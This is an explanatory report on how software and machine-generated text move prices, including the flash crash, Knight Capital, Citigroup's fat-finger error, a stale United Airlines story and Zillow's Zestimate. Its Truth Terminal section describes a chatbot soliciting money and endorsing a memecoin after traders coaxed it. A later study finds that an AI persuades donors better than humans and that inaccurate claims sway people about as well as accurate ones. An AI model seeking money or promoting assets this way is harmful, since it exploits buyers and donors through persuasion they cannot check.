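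The possibility that trades would be cancelled had discouraged buyers during the crash. For example, a trader might buy a share at $15 that was worth $40 at 2:40, then immediately sell it at $20 for a profit of $5. Officials cancel the purchase because it was 62.5 percent below the earlier price, but let the sale stand because it was only 50 percent below. She now has to deliver a share she does not own, and if the price is back at $40, she loses $20 by buying one to deliver. Traders had no way to know that day how far below the earlier price a trade had to be for officials to cancel it. In September the SEC approved more objective rules for cancelling trades.

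Regulators also introduced a pause for individual shares. If a share's price moved 10 percent within five minutes, trading in it would stop nationwide for five minutes. They applied the rule to S&P 500 shares in June 2010 and to a wider set of securities in September. The new pause was 60 times as long as the E-mini pause, which makes sense if people trading shares had needed time to check their data and decide.

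### Who or what caused the flash crash?

The Chicago exchange's owner, CME Group, rejected the idea that trading in its E-mini had caused the crash. According to *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010), a blog post that reprints part of its response, the company described the 75,000 contracts as genuine hedging by an institution with a $75 billion portfolio. CME had an interest in defending its market, but the timing of the sale gives it a good argument. The institution sold more than half of the contracts after the low, at 7,000 a minute compared with 2,700 earlier, and prices rose as it sold. If the slower selling had driven the market down, the faster selling should have hurt prices too.

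According to the regulators' figures, investors who were net sellers before the pause sold about 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while net buyers bought only about 50,000 more than they sold. These figures exclude intermediaries and arbitrageurs. The fund accounted for about 35,000 of the net sales. Without it, net sales would have been about 45,000, slightly less than net purchases. This assumes that nobody else would have behaved differently, which is unlikely, because low prices attracted some of the buyers and frightened some of the sellers. But it suggests that the fund's sale was large compared with the number of willing buyers at the time, which rose after the pause.

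Most people at an industry conference doubted that one trade could explain the crash and instead blamed nearly everyone else in the business, according to WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain*. *HFT quote bombardment blamed for flash crash in May* reported a claim by Nanex, a market data company, that high-frequency firms had deliberately tried to overload the market's systems with quotes. The regulators did not think that significant data delays were the primary cause, although they accepted that doubts about data had affected what traders did. Their finding weakens Nanex's theory but doesn't rule out that someone sent a flood of quotes.

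Andrei Kirilenko, a former chief economist at the CFTC, and his colleagues compared trading on 6 May with the previous three days. High-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the calmer days, so it is hard to argue that their programs malfunctioned or that their owners panicked. In a summary for an LSE blog, the researchers added that these firms differ from traditional market makers because they tend to buy just before prices rise and sell just before prices fall. The firms that traded most could therefore behave normally and still do little to slow a crash.

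In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. They alleged that he had used a program to place large sell orders and keep moving them so that nobody could fill them. This practice, called spoofing, works entirely through other traders, who lower their own prices when they or their programs detect what looks like a large number of sellers. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and a judge later sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention.

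His plea establishes that he spoofed the market, but not that he caused the crash. The authorities claimed only that he had contributed to an imbalance between buy and sell orders. They said he switched off the program shortly before the steepest part of the fall. He had also used similar methods on many other days without a crash. His orders may have made a thin market thinner, but they are unlikely to have been the main cause.

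In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit", which fits the evidence. Without the fund's sale, prices probably would not have fallen so far at that moment, but the sale would have done much less harm if more investors had been ready to buy. For the penny trades to happen, many firms also had to stop trading within the same few minutes.

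### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in installing software. Knight handled about 10 percent of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what the software and the staff did. It is a settlement order, and Knight neither admitted nor denied its findings.

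Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code for it on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the counting step to another part of the program, and nobody tested Power Peg afterwards. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders carrying this signal reached the eighth server, it sent small orders without stopping.

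Starting at about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened, Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 automatic e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on the messages, which Knight had not designed as alerts and employees did not generally read. The SEC found that including the e-mails in routine monitoring, or having a second person check the installation, could have prevented the event.

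Soon after the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account where Knight temporarily held trades it could not match to customers' orders. The software did not enforce the account's $2 million limit, and the monitoring screen did not show it, so anyone watching had to know it already. The account held several kinds of position, which made it hard to tell where this one had come from.

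Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency. The technology team looked for the fault while the program went on trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still had Power Peg, so they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and $3.15 billion of short positions. In 37 of the companies, the share price moved more than 10 percent and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

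Most of the Knight episode was a direct effect of software on prices. People contributed mainly by trying to fix the fault, and they made it worse by removing new code that was working correctly. The SEC did not say when the team removed it or how much of the $460 million loss resulted, so nobody can divide the loss between the original fault and the attempted repair. It was reasonable to guess that the new code was at fault, since the problem appeared on its first day in use. The more important decision was to keep the program connected to the market while the team investigated. The SEC said that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

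### Citigroup and the 711 alerts

In May 2018, a client of Citigroup's London trading firm wanted to move its shareholdings from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares of one company at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each was worth more than its €20 million limit. *Final Notice* (2024), an account of the firm's failings by Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, reports that the staff handling rejections saw the purchase but not the matching sale, and did not know that the two belonged together. They split the purchase in two and resubmitted 2,000,000 shares with no price limit. That purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

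A far larger error followed on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. A trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The TRADE's *Trader's error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty* reports that the trader typed the value into the field for the number of units, creating an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. This implies that each unit was worth about $7,650.

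The order system responded with 711 alerts, made up of 65 hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and 646 soft blocks, which a trader can. They appeared in one pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines. The system let the trader dismiss the soft blocks without scrolling down to read the rest, and the trader did so, according to LBC's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in 'fat-finger' error*.

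The trader formally overrode a machine's warning, but had seen at most a fortieth of the alerts and did not know what the order was worth, so this was hardly a considered judgement that the system was wrong. The Prudential Regulation Authority also blamed the design. The firm's New York desk had a hard block on the total value of a basket, which would have stopped the entire order. The London desk had no such block, and its hard limit for any single company's shares within a basket was $2 billion. Citigroup later cut that limit to $250 million.

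The hard blocks that did exist stopped $255 billion of the order, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), another British regulator. The FCA calculated that the remaining $189 billion went to an execution algorithm, which was supposed to sell the shares in portions over the rest of the day. The Prudential Regulation Authority put that amount at $196 billion.

Two monitoring teams could have caught the mistake at this stage. The first relied on a system that filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, so it missed most of the value of those orders. The second was on planned leave, and the colleagues covering for it did not react to 284 alerts, each about an order above the $25 million maximum. Neither team warned the trader, who discovered the error alone and cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it.

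By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had intended. The Prudential Regulation Authority wrote only that the sales coincided with sharp movements in several European share indices. Its summary does not separate the direct effect of the sales from the reactions of other traders who saw prices falling. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The market could have fared much worse, but the algorithm had sold less than 1 percent of the shares it had received, and its slow schedule gave the trader time to notice.

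## Can text chosen or written by software move a price?

On the morning of 8 September 2008, some traders read that United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy, and within minutes its parent company's shares lost three-quarters of their value. The article was almost six years old. The *Chicago Tribune* had published it in December 2002, when the company did file for bankruptcy.

### How an old story became news

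Over the weekend, the article appeared in a list of the most-viewed business stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper with the same owner as the *Tribune*. Google's news software scanned the page and added the article to its index. On Monday, an employee of a small research firm, Income Securities Advisors, found it while searching Google for bankruptcies and sent a summary to Bloomberg's service for financial professionals. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reconstructs the rest of the day from press reports and trading data.

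| Time | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | Market closes | $12.30 |
| Monday, 10:53 | Employee sends the summary to Bloomberg's service | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | Sharp fall begins | No figure |
| 11:00 | Lowest price of the day | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | Bloomberg News runs a headline citing the article | No figure |
| 11:07 | Nasdaq halts trading | About $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | Halted |
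| 11:29 | Bloomberg publishes a correction | Halted |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| 4:00 | Market closes | $10.92 |

The Bloomberg News headline can't have started the fall, because it appeared three minutes after the low. The employee's summary is a more likely cause, since it went out a few minutes before the selling began. The shares had climbed back to about $8 before Bloomberg reported any denial. Some buyers may have noticed that the story was old, because it put United's share price at 97 cents when the shares had opened that morning at around $12. Others may just have thought $3 was cheap.

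Tribune Co. and Google blamed each other's software. According to Benton Institute's *Internet-fueled Panic Rocks United Stock*, Tribune initially suggested that Google's search engine had brought the story out of the archive and sent it enough readers to put it on the most-viewed list. Google replied that its crawler had picked up the story only because it was already on that list, with the weekend's date next to it. Both companies could be partly right, because a list ranked by clicks and a search engine that crawls it can form a feedback loop in which a few readers are enough to make an old page look like news.

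David Schaper reported for NPR that the research firm also blamed the date, insisting that the Google result was dated 8 September 2008, while a Tribune spokesman said the content was clearly about 2002. If the firm was right, journalists had written a true story and software had made it false by adding one wrong detail, the date.

A person still had to pass the article on. Techdirt's *United Airlines Shares Plummet 75% On Misinformation; Blame Game Begins* (2008) reported that the employee searched for "united bankruptcy 2008", which would mean the employee was already looking for the news the article seemed to contain. Schaper described a more general search for new bankruptcy filings. Either way, a phone call to United would probably have stopped the summary from going out.

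### A week to recover

False information usually reaches a market mixed with true information, so its effect is hard to isolate. Here the report and its correction should have cancelled out, since United had not filed for bankruptcy and by the afternoon everyone could know that. The price should have gone straight back to where it would have been anyway. To estimate where that was, Carvalho and colleagues used this model:

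United's return = c + β₁ × market return + β₂ × airline return + β₃ × oil return + e

Each return is measured in excess of the interest rate on a safe loan, c is a constant, and e is the part of the return particular to United. The economists fitted the model to 15-minute data from March to 5 September 2008, where it explained about 40 percent of the variation in United's returns. For the days after that, they put in the actual returns on the market, airlines and oil, and set e to zero, to estimate what United's share price would have been without any news about the company, true or false.

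For the rest of the week, the shares averaged 19 percent below this estimate. They reached it on 16 September, the seventh trading day counting the Monday as the first, and over the following week the gap averaged 0.3 percent.

Since the model misses about 60 percent of the normal movement in United's shares, some gap would have been unsurprising. In the version that uses daily data, the standard error for one day is about 6 percent. Errors accumulate with the square root of the number of days, so after three days a band of two standard errors extends

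2 × √3 × 6 ≈ 21 percent

on either side of the estimate. United was still below the band at the end of the third day, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Other bad news about United could also have kept the price down, but it would have to have arrived on the same morning as the false report and worn off within a week.

Carvalho and colleagues tested several explanations for the delay, and none explained it well. Trading volume was at or above normal and the gap between buying and selling prices was close to its average, which suggests that the scare had not driven traders away. The shares were also not unusually volatile for days, as they should have been if investors had become suspicious of all news about United. Lehman Brothers collapsed the following Monday, and United had recently agreed a large deal with a bank that also did business with Lehman, but adding the health of American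 banks to the model barely changed the results. *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise?* (2011), the economists' summary for general readers, leaves the delay unexplained.

The story also drove down shares in four airlines that it did not mention. American, Continental, Delta and US Airways fell by 26 to 32 percent at their lowest points and closed 2.5 to 5.3 percent down. At the lows, United and these four airlines had together lost about $3.5 billion in market value. Some traders may have thought a bankruptcy at United was a bad sign for other airlines, and others may have sold because they saw airline shares falling.

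The evidence that the article moved the price is about as strong as evidence from a real market can be, but the evidence for how much the software contributed is weaker, because Tribune and Google each had a reason to blame the other. Still, the employee probably would not have come across the article that morning if a list or an index had not presented it as current.

### A hacked account and a fake photograph

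On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow fell by about 1 percent within a few minutes and recovered almost as fast once the agency and the White House denied the story. Many commentators said that trading programs had scanned the message for alarming words and sold. That would make the case almost the reverse of the United one, in which software picked out the text and a person passed it on.

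The speed of the fall fits the explanation that programs read the message and sold, but doesn't prove it. A trader can read one short sentence and sell within seconds, and some programs may have sold only because the price was falling. If programs did read the message and sell, they influenced the market through human decisions only where people then sold because they saw prices drop.

On 22 May 2023, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. An image generator probably made it, and accounts with paid verification badges helped circulate it. The S&P 500 dipped by about 0.3 percent and recovered within minutes, after local officials said there had been no explosion. The index often moves that much on an ordinary day, so the timing is the only evidence that the picture caused the dip.

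### Truth Terminal and the GOAT coin

A stranger created the cryptocurrency associated with the chatbot Truth Terminal, traders gave the bot its fortune, and a man in New Zealand approved its posts. In the popular version of the story, the chatbot created the coin itself and became a millionaire.

That man was Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher in Wellington. He had been running an experiment in which chatbots talked to each other in endless loops. In one conversation, which he had nudged along, they invented a religion around Goatse, an obscene picture that internet pranksters have tricked each other into viewing since 1999. Ayrey later trained a version of Llama, Meta's language model, on his own conversations with Claude Opus, a chatbot made by Anthropic. Pirate Wires, an online magazine that interviewed him, reported that a coding mistake filled the training data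 with exchanges in which Claude had refused his requests. The resulting bot was crude and funny, and it constantly brought up Goatse. In the summer of 2024 Ayrey gave it an account on X, formerly Twitter.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Netscape, came across the account within weeks. The bot told him it needed money for hardware, technical help and a stipend for Ayrey, and in July Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, the bot also posted that it planned to launch a crypto token open only to people who had engaged with it enough. This may be one reason so many people later believed the bot had created GOAT.

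The bot did not create GOAT, short for Goatseus Maximus. The coin is a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke, with no business behind it. In a BBC feature, *An AI became a crypto millionaire. Now it's fighting to become a person*, Walker (2025) reports that an anonymous account with few followers replied to one of the bot's posts on 10 October 2024 with a link to the new coin. The bot had already been posting about "Goatseus Maximus", so whoever made the coin took the name from the bot. The bot then endorsed the coin. On 13 October Ayrey explained on X that the bot "didn't actually make it", in a post that the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reprinted.

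ForkLog reported that by then GOAT had risen nearly 2,000 percent in two days and had a market capitalisation of $150 million. It passed $1 billion about a month after the launch, and Pirate Wires put the peak at $1.3 billion. By October 2025 it was worth around $80 million, about 94 percent below that peak.

These figures overstate how much money people put in. Market capitalisation is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins in existence, so a few purchases at a higher price can add millions to it. The bot's wealth is overstated in the same way, because nobody could have sold that many memecoins without pushing their prices down. Walker gives the peak value of its holdings as about $50 million in one passage and more than $66 million in another. The coins came from people who sent them free, hoping the bot would promote them, not from successful trading.

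### Who decided what the bot posted?

Ayrey said that the bot read its feed and generated possible replies but could not post without him. If a reply was truly awful, he prompted it for others, and he told Walker that he tried to choose the one that best represented what the AI intended. In an interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he described selecting branches of the bot's output and steering towards the ones that seemed new. This contradicts *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, in which Squiffs described the account as controlled entirely by artificial intelligence.

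Ayrey was therefore an approver, but he had more control than a landlord who looks at one suggested rent. He could ask for another answer as often as he liked, and readers never saw the answers he rejected. He had also chosen the conversations used to train the model. People also did other work credited to the bot. For example, Protos' *Crypto's most popular AI 'bot' Truth Terminal can't launch its own website* reported that the bot had not created the GOAT website attributed to it.

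Ayrey said that he had asked the bot several times whether it endorsed or condemned the coin, and that it endorsed the coin in basically every branch. He then approved the post. If this is accurate, his selection didn't change the bot's answer, but he did decide to ask the question and publish the reply, and he could have decided against either. Anyone who had read the bot's months of posts about Goatse could also have guessed that it was very likely to approve of a coin named after Goatse.

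Nearly all of this rests on Ayrey's word. He had some reason to play down his own role, because the project was more interesting if the bot made its own choices. He also came to have a financial interest. According to IQ.wiki, an online cryptocurrency encyclopedia, he disclosed on 21 October that he held 1.25 million GOAT. Coins from pump.fun, the website where GOAT was launched, normally have a supply of one billion, so his holding would have been worth about $1.6 million at the $1.3 billion peak. He said trading on his inside knowledge would go against his integrity.

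Traders influenced the posts too. Squiffs reported that people who had bought GOAT quickly coaxed the bot into discussing it, to draw attention to their investment. Others made thousands of coins in the bot's honour and wrote to it constantly. Pirate Wires reported that the bot once posted about a coin after somebody threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. In this feedback loop, traders wrote to the bot, Ayrey approved some of its replies, and other traders bought coins after reading them. Ayrey eventually added a filter to reduce the bot's conversations about cryptocurrency.

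### Did the endorsement move the price?

The bot's endorsement probably mattered a great deal at the start. Almost all memecoins fail, and this one came from an anonymous account that hardly anybody followed. Without the endorsement, traders would have had little reason to choose it over the other coins that appeared that day. But the bot's earlier posts had given the coin its name and its joke, and some people might have bought it even if the bot had never replied.

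The endorsement cannot easily explain the whole rise. ForkLog's figures imply that GOAT was worth about $7 million two days before it reached $150 million, and most of the rise from $150 million to $1.3 billion came over the next few weeks. By then, everyone who followed the coin knew about the endorsement. Later posts by the bot and Ayrey praising GOAT may have helped, but the coin's story was also spreading. ForkLog noted that the early surge came with rumours that the bot had created GOAT and was funded by Andreessen's firm. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, a timeline of the affair, argued that investors could now justify buying this coin over millions of others because AI agents had spent months preparing the ground for it.

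If that is right, many people bought GOAT because of what they believed about the bot, not because its post persuaded them that the coin was worth having. Some of those beliefs were false. A buyer who thought a machine had invented the coin by itself was responding to publicity about the software, not to its output. Many others may have bought only because the price was rising.

On 29 October, hackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to advertise their own memecoin. They evidently thought a connection with the project would attract buyers even without a post from the bot, which suggests that the bot's own words were not essential for promoting a coin. Fartcoin, another coin based on the bot's posts, also benefited from the attention and reached $2.4 billion in January 2025. But thousands of other coins with the same inspiration never came close, so it is hard to credit the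 bot's posts alone for the success of GOAT and Fartcoin.

Trades on a blockchain are public, so a researcher could match purchases of GOAT to the bot's posts minute by minute, much as economists did for United. This would not fully separate the effect of the endorsement from that of the publicity, because news about the bot spread on the same website, often within minutes of its posts. The clearest test would have been to choose at random which coins the bot endorsed.

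### A trial with real money

Kevin Munger, a political scientist, told Walker that Truth Terminal suggested people would soon use such tools to get others to send money to the tools' owners. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested something similar for a charity, randomly assigning people to conversations.

Researchers recruited 2,888 people online and gave each of them a £1 bonus. Each person had a text conversation and could then donate any part of the bonus to Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Others talked to one of 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, and the best could win prizes of up to £1,000. A control group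 chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Nobody was told whether their partner was a person or a machine.

| Conversation partner | Number of people | Extra donation compared with control | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Professional canvasser | 1,019 | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |
| AI on a neutral topic | 341 | None (baseline) | None |

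On average, the AI raised 14.7p more per person than the canvassers did. The share of people it persuaded to give was 6 percentage points higher, and those who gave also gave more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is less certain than the 14.7p difference, because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p.

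Three related experiments measured changes in people's opinions on British policy, rather than their donations. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Compared with a control chat, ordinary online workers shifted the ratings by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2 and elite debaters by 8.3. The AI systems shifted them more than any of these groups did, and by 4.6 points more than the debaters.

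The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of text it could produce. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers slowed the AI down and limited its messages to about the length of the debaters', it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims also changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The researchers did not slow the AI down in the donation experiment, so we don't know whether its lead there had the same cause.

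The setting also favoured software, because canvassers usually work face to face but here had to type and could not paste in prepared text. The participants had signed up for paid surveys and were giving away a pound they had just received. Someone deciding whether to put her savings into a memecoin has more to lose and more reason to be suspicious.

Despite those limits, the trial is much stronger evidence than the GOAT episode that text written by software can change what people do with money. Random assignment rules out the possibility that generous people chose to talk to the AI, and no human approved the AI's messages one at a time. But a donation has no market price. One person's gift didn't change what the next person saw, whereas every purchase of GOAT could push up the price and attract more buyers. A small effect on each reader could therefore become a large effect on a price, or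 disappear as sceptical traders sold.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and the same choice, and could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers. This matters much less to someone promoting a memecoin, who may need buyers for only a few days, than to a charity that depends on regular gifts.

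## Do online home valuations change what houses sell for?

Houses are hard to price because no two are quite alike and most people buy or sell one only every ten years or so. Zillow, the leading American property website, publishes a free computed value, the Zestimate, for about 104 million homes. On the page of a home for sale, the Zestimate appears directly below the asking price. Because it is only information, there is no record of which sellers and buyers relied on it.

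### How Zillow computes the number

Zillow's method of valuing homes resembles an estate agent's. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, explain that the software averages the prices of similar homes that were recently on the market. It may use hundreds of these homes, where an agent might use several. It also draws on public records, agents' listings and details that owners submit.

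When an owner lists her home, Zillow factors in her asking price, and the Zestimate moves towards it. After the sale, Zillow factors in the sale price as well. Both prices also affect the Zestimates of comparable homes, whose owners may look at those numbers when they decide to sell, completing a feedback loop.

In March 2022 Zillow claimed a median error for its home value estimates of 1.9 percent for homes on the market and 6.9 percent for all others. Much of the difference probably comes from the asking price, which the seller has just supplied. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that software can value a house to within 2 percent without an asking price.

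### Three changes to the algorithm

An extra bedroom or a popular location raises both a home's Zestimate and its sale price. To isolate the Zestimate's effect, Fu and colleagues used Zillow's revisions of its algorithm in April, June and October 2019 as a natural experiment, since these changed the Zestimates but not the homes.

From March 2019 to March 2021, researchers collected data about every two weeks on some 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. Their main sample contains the 38,491 homes that went on sale. Recording Zestimates as they appeared was important because Zillow's "Zestimate history" shows what the current algorithm would have computed in the past, not what visitors saw.

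Suppose a revision makes the algorithm add $10,000 more than before for a second bathroom. The Zestimates of two-bathroom homes rise by $10,000 overnight, though buyers want second bathrooms no more than before. If owners of these homes then raise their asking prices relative to those of one-bathroom homes, the Zestimate is the likely reason. The economists made this comparison for many features at once. It works as long as people did not change how much they valued the same features at the same time.

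For homes listed in 2019, a 1 percent rise in the Zestimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.733 percent. For homes listed within about a month of a revision, the increase was 0.579 percent. This narrower comparison is safer because tastes have less time to shift within a few weeks than between April and October. A garden, for example, may be easier to sell in spring. By both estimates, sellers seem to rely heavily on the Zestimate when setting asking prices.

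Buyers responded far less. Among homes with the same asking price, a 1 percent higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.081 percent, or about $320 on a $400,000 home. This estimate comes from only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, because Texas does not require public disclosure of sale prices. Without the June revision, the estimate drops to 0.054 percent and is no longer distinguishable from zero. The economists found no clear effect on whether a home sold or how long it took to sell.

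*Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source* (Yu, 2020) provides some support from another city. It found that sale prices responded to shocks to the Zestimate among 120,482 homes sold around Philadelphia. People relied on the Zestimate more when they had trouble agreeing on a home's value from their own information.

### Following a $20,000 error

Suppose Zillow values a home at $420,000 when the correct figure is $400,000. Without that estimate, the owner would have asked for $400,000 and received it. The table shows the effect of this 5 percent error, calculated with the equations Fu and colleagues used to simulate a housing market.

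| Stage | How the error reaches it | Error in dollars | Error in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zestimate before listing | Starting error | $20,000 | 5.0 |
| Asking price | 0.733 × 20,000 | $14,660 | 3.7 |
| Zestimate after listing | 20,000 + 0.565 × 14,660 | $28,283 | 7.1 |
| Sale price | 0.081 × 28,283 | $2,291 | 0.6 |
| Zestimates of comparable homes | Average of asking and sale price errors | $8,476 | 2.1 |

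An error in the Zestimate grows when the home goes on the market. A Zestimate that is too high leads the seller to ask for more, and the higher asking price then raises the Zestimate. In the simulation, the software keeps the old Zestimate and adds 0.565 of the excess in the asking price to it. The error becomes much smaller at the next stage because buyers respond weakly.

The last row assumes that every home in the area starts with the same 5 percent error, and that the software averages equal numbers of asking prices and sale prices. The next owners to sell then see Zestimates that are 2.1 percent too high. The error falls to 0.9 percent after the second round and below 0.4 percent after the third. If only one comparable home in a hundred has the error, the average moves by about $85, and errors in opposite directions cancel out.

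Fu and colleagues attribute the fading mainly to every coefficient being below one. The exact condition is that each full turn of the loop returns less error than it started with, and here it returns 42 percent of it. The fading takes time because homes can stay on the market for many weeks. When the economists raised all Zestimates by an average of 20 percent in their simulation, prices took about 60 weeks to return to normal.

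However, the simulation lets the Zestimate affect the sale price directly but ignores the effect of the asking price. In the economists' data, a 1 percent higher asking price goes with a 0.939 percent higher sale price. Much of this probably reflects quality, since better homes have higher asking prices and also sell for more. But in the extreme case, if all of it were cause and effect, the sale price in the example would be about $16,100 too high instead of $2,300. Each round would then keep 77 percent of the error, which would take seven rounds instead of two to fall below 1 percent.

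### The pandemic as a test

Fu and colleagues then looked for the same fading in actual prices. On 13 March 2020, the US government declared a national emergency over COVID-19, surprising owners who had already set their asking prices. Relative to those asking prices, homes listed in the previous month sold for more in some ZIP codes and less in others than their features and the pattern of 2019 sales would suggest. The economists treated these differences as accidental. If the feedback loop preserves errors, the ZIP codes that did well that spring should have stayed ahead.

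For homes listed in May and June, sale prices were about 4.7 percent higher in the ZIP codes with positive disturbances than in those with negative ones. The difference was 2.7 percent for July and August listings and 1.7 percent for September and October. By November and December it had turned slightly negative. Asking prices took longer to converge. They were still 4.9 percent higher in July and August, but by the end of the year the difference had fallen to 2.3 percent and was not statistically significant.

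The simulation predicts this, but the test is not very sensitive. The year-end estimates have a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points either way, so a difference of a few percent could have persisted. The economists also had no comparable ZIP codes without Zestimates. Buyers looking for better value elsewhere might have closed the gap even without Zillow.

### When people trust the reported accuracy

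A feedback loop can do harm without pushing average prices up or down. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, describe a mathematical model in which the algorithm becomes overconfident. A seller's valuation is a weighted average of her own estimate and the computed price:

valuation = (1 − α) × own estimate + α × computed price

Here α is her reliance on the algorithm. It depends on how accurate the two estimates seem to be:

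α = h² ÷ (h² + r²)

where h is the typical error in people's own estimates and r is the algorithm's typical error as the company reports it. Since nobody can observe a home's true value, the company measures r by comparing computed prices with sale prices. Once people use the computed prices to decide what to pay, the two move closer together. The reported error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − α, even if the algorithm is no better than before.

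Malik and Manzoor give an example with homes worth $1 million. People's own estimates are typically off by $10,000, and the company finds an error of $20,000 before it publishes any computed prices. The formulas then give these results:

| Round | Reliance on the algorithm | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 0 | $20,000 |
| First | 0.20 | $16,000 |
| Second | 0.28 | $14,400 |
| Third | 0.33 | $13,500 |
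| Eventually | 0.50 | $10,000 |

The algorithm's true error never falls below $18,700. Sellers end up giving its valuations as much weight as their own judgement, although its errors are nearly twice as large as theirs.

This example is right at a threshold. If the reported error starts at less than twice people's own error, the same formulas raise reliance to 1, meaning that people use only the computed price. An algorithm that starts with a reported error of about $14,100 is better than the one in the table, but it leads to this worse result. Every home sells for exactly the computed price, so the company's reported error falls to zero, even though prices can become erratic and have no connection to what buyers would otherwise have paid.

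Malik and Manzoor agree with Fu and colleagues that an error in one home's valuation fades, and they do not predict price bubbles. The papers disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about trust. In Fu and colleagues' simulation, sellers respond to the Zestimate by the same amount in every round, however accurate it seems. In Malik and Manzoor's model, sellers respond more as the reported error falls, and neither the sellers nor the company corrects for the false confidence.

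The two papers also measure different things. Fu and colleagues tracked average prices, which can be right even if half the homes sell for $30,000 too much and the other half for $30,000 too little. When they added errors that averaged zero, average prices hardly changed, but this does not rule out the kind of damage that concerns Malik and Manzoor.

So far, people seem to rely on the Zestimate less than the model implies. Malik and Manzoor estimated from Zillow's data that a $10,000 increase in the Zestimate raises the expected sale price by $1,500, a reliance of 15 percent. They cite older studies that put people's own valuation errors at between 5.3 and 16 percent. With a Zestimate error of 6.9 percent, their formula would give a reliance of 37 to 84 percent. The comparison is rough because these errors come from different kinds of studies, but even the low end is more than double the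 reliance they found. However, reliance did vary with the width of the range Zillow displays around each Zestimate, which supports one part of the model.

Zillow also makes corrections. Fu and colleagues found that it was more likely to hide a Zestimate that was far from the asking price. After Zillow released a major update to the algorithm in June 2021, the average error fell from 4.36 to 3.41 percent, but the displayed range widened from 22.7 to 24.7 percent, according to Malik and Manzoor. They suggest that the old range had been too narrow, but acknowledge that this does not confirm their model. If they are right, Zillow eventually addressed the algorithm's overconfidence, which their model assumes it will not do.

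In the model, sellers can end up worse off than with no algorithm, but a study of Pittsburgh suggests that they benefit from one. NYU Stern's *Zillow's Zestimate* summarizes the study, in which Fu and four co-authors examined 4,027 homes listed between February and October 2019. They estimated that the Zestimate raised sellers' profits by 4.36 percent and buyers' surplus by 5.94 percent. A buyer's surplus is what a home is worth to her minus what she pays. Both sides can gain because a seller who is more certain of her home's value can wait for a buyer who wants it more.

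The Zestimate was less accurate in poor neighbourhoods, but people there gained more from it because they had been less certain of home values beforehand. Its errors still hurt some owners, since homes it overvalued could take longer to sell and those it undervalued could sell for less. The estimated gains depend on how the researchers modelled what people would have done without the Zestimate.

### Investors with their own models

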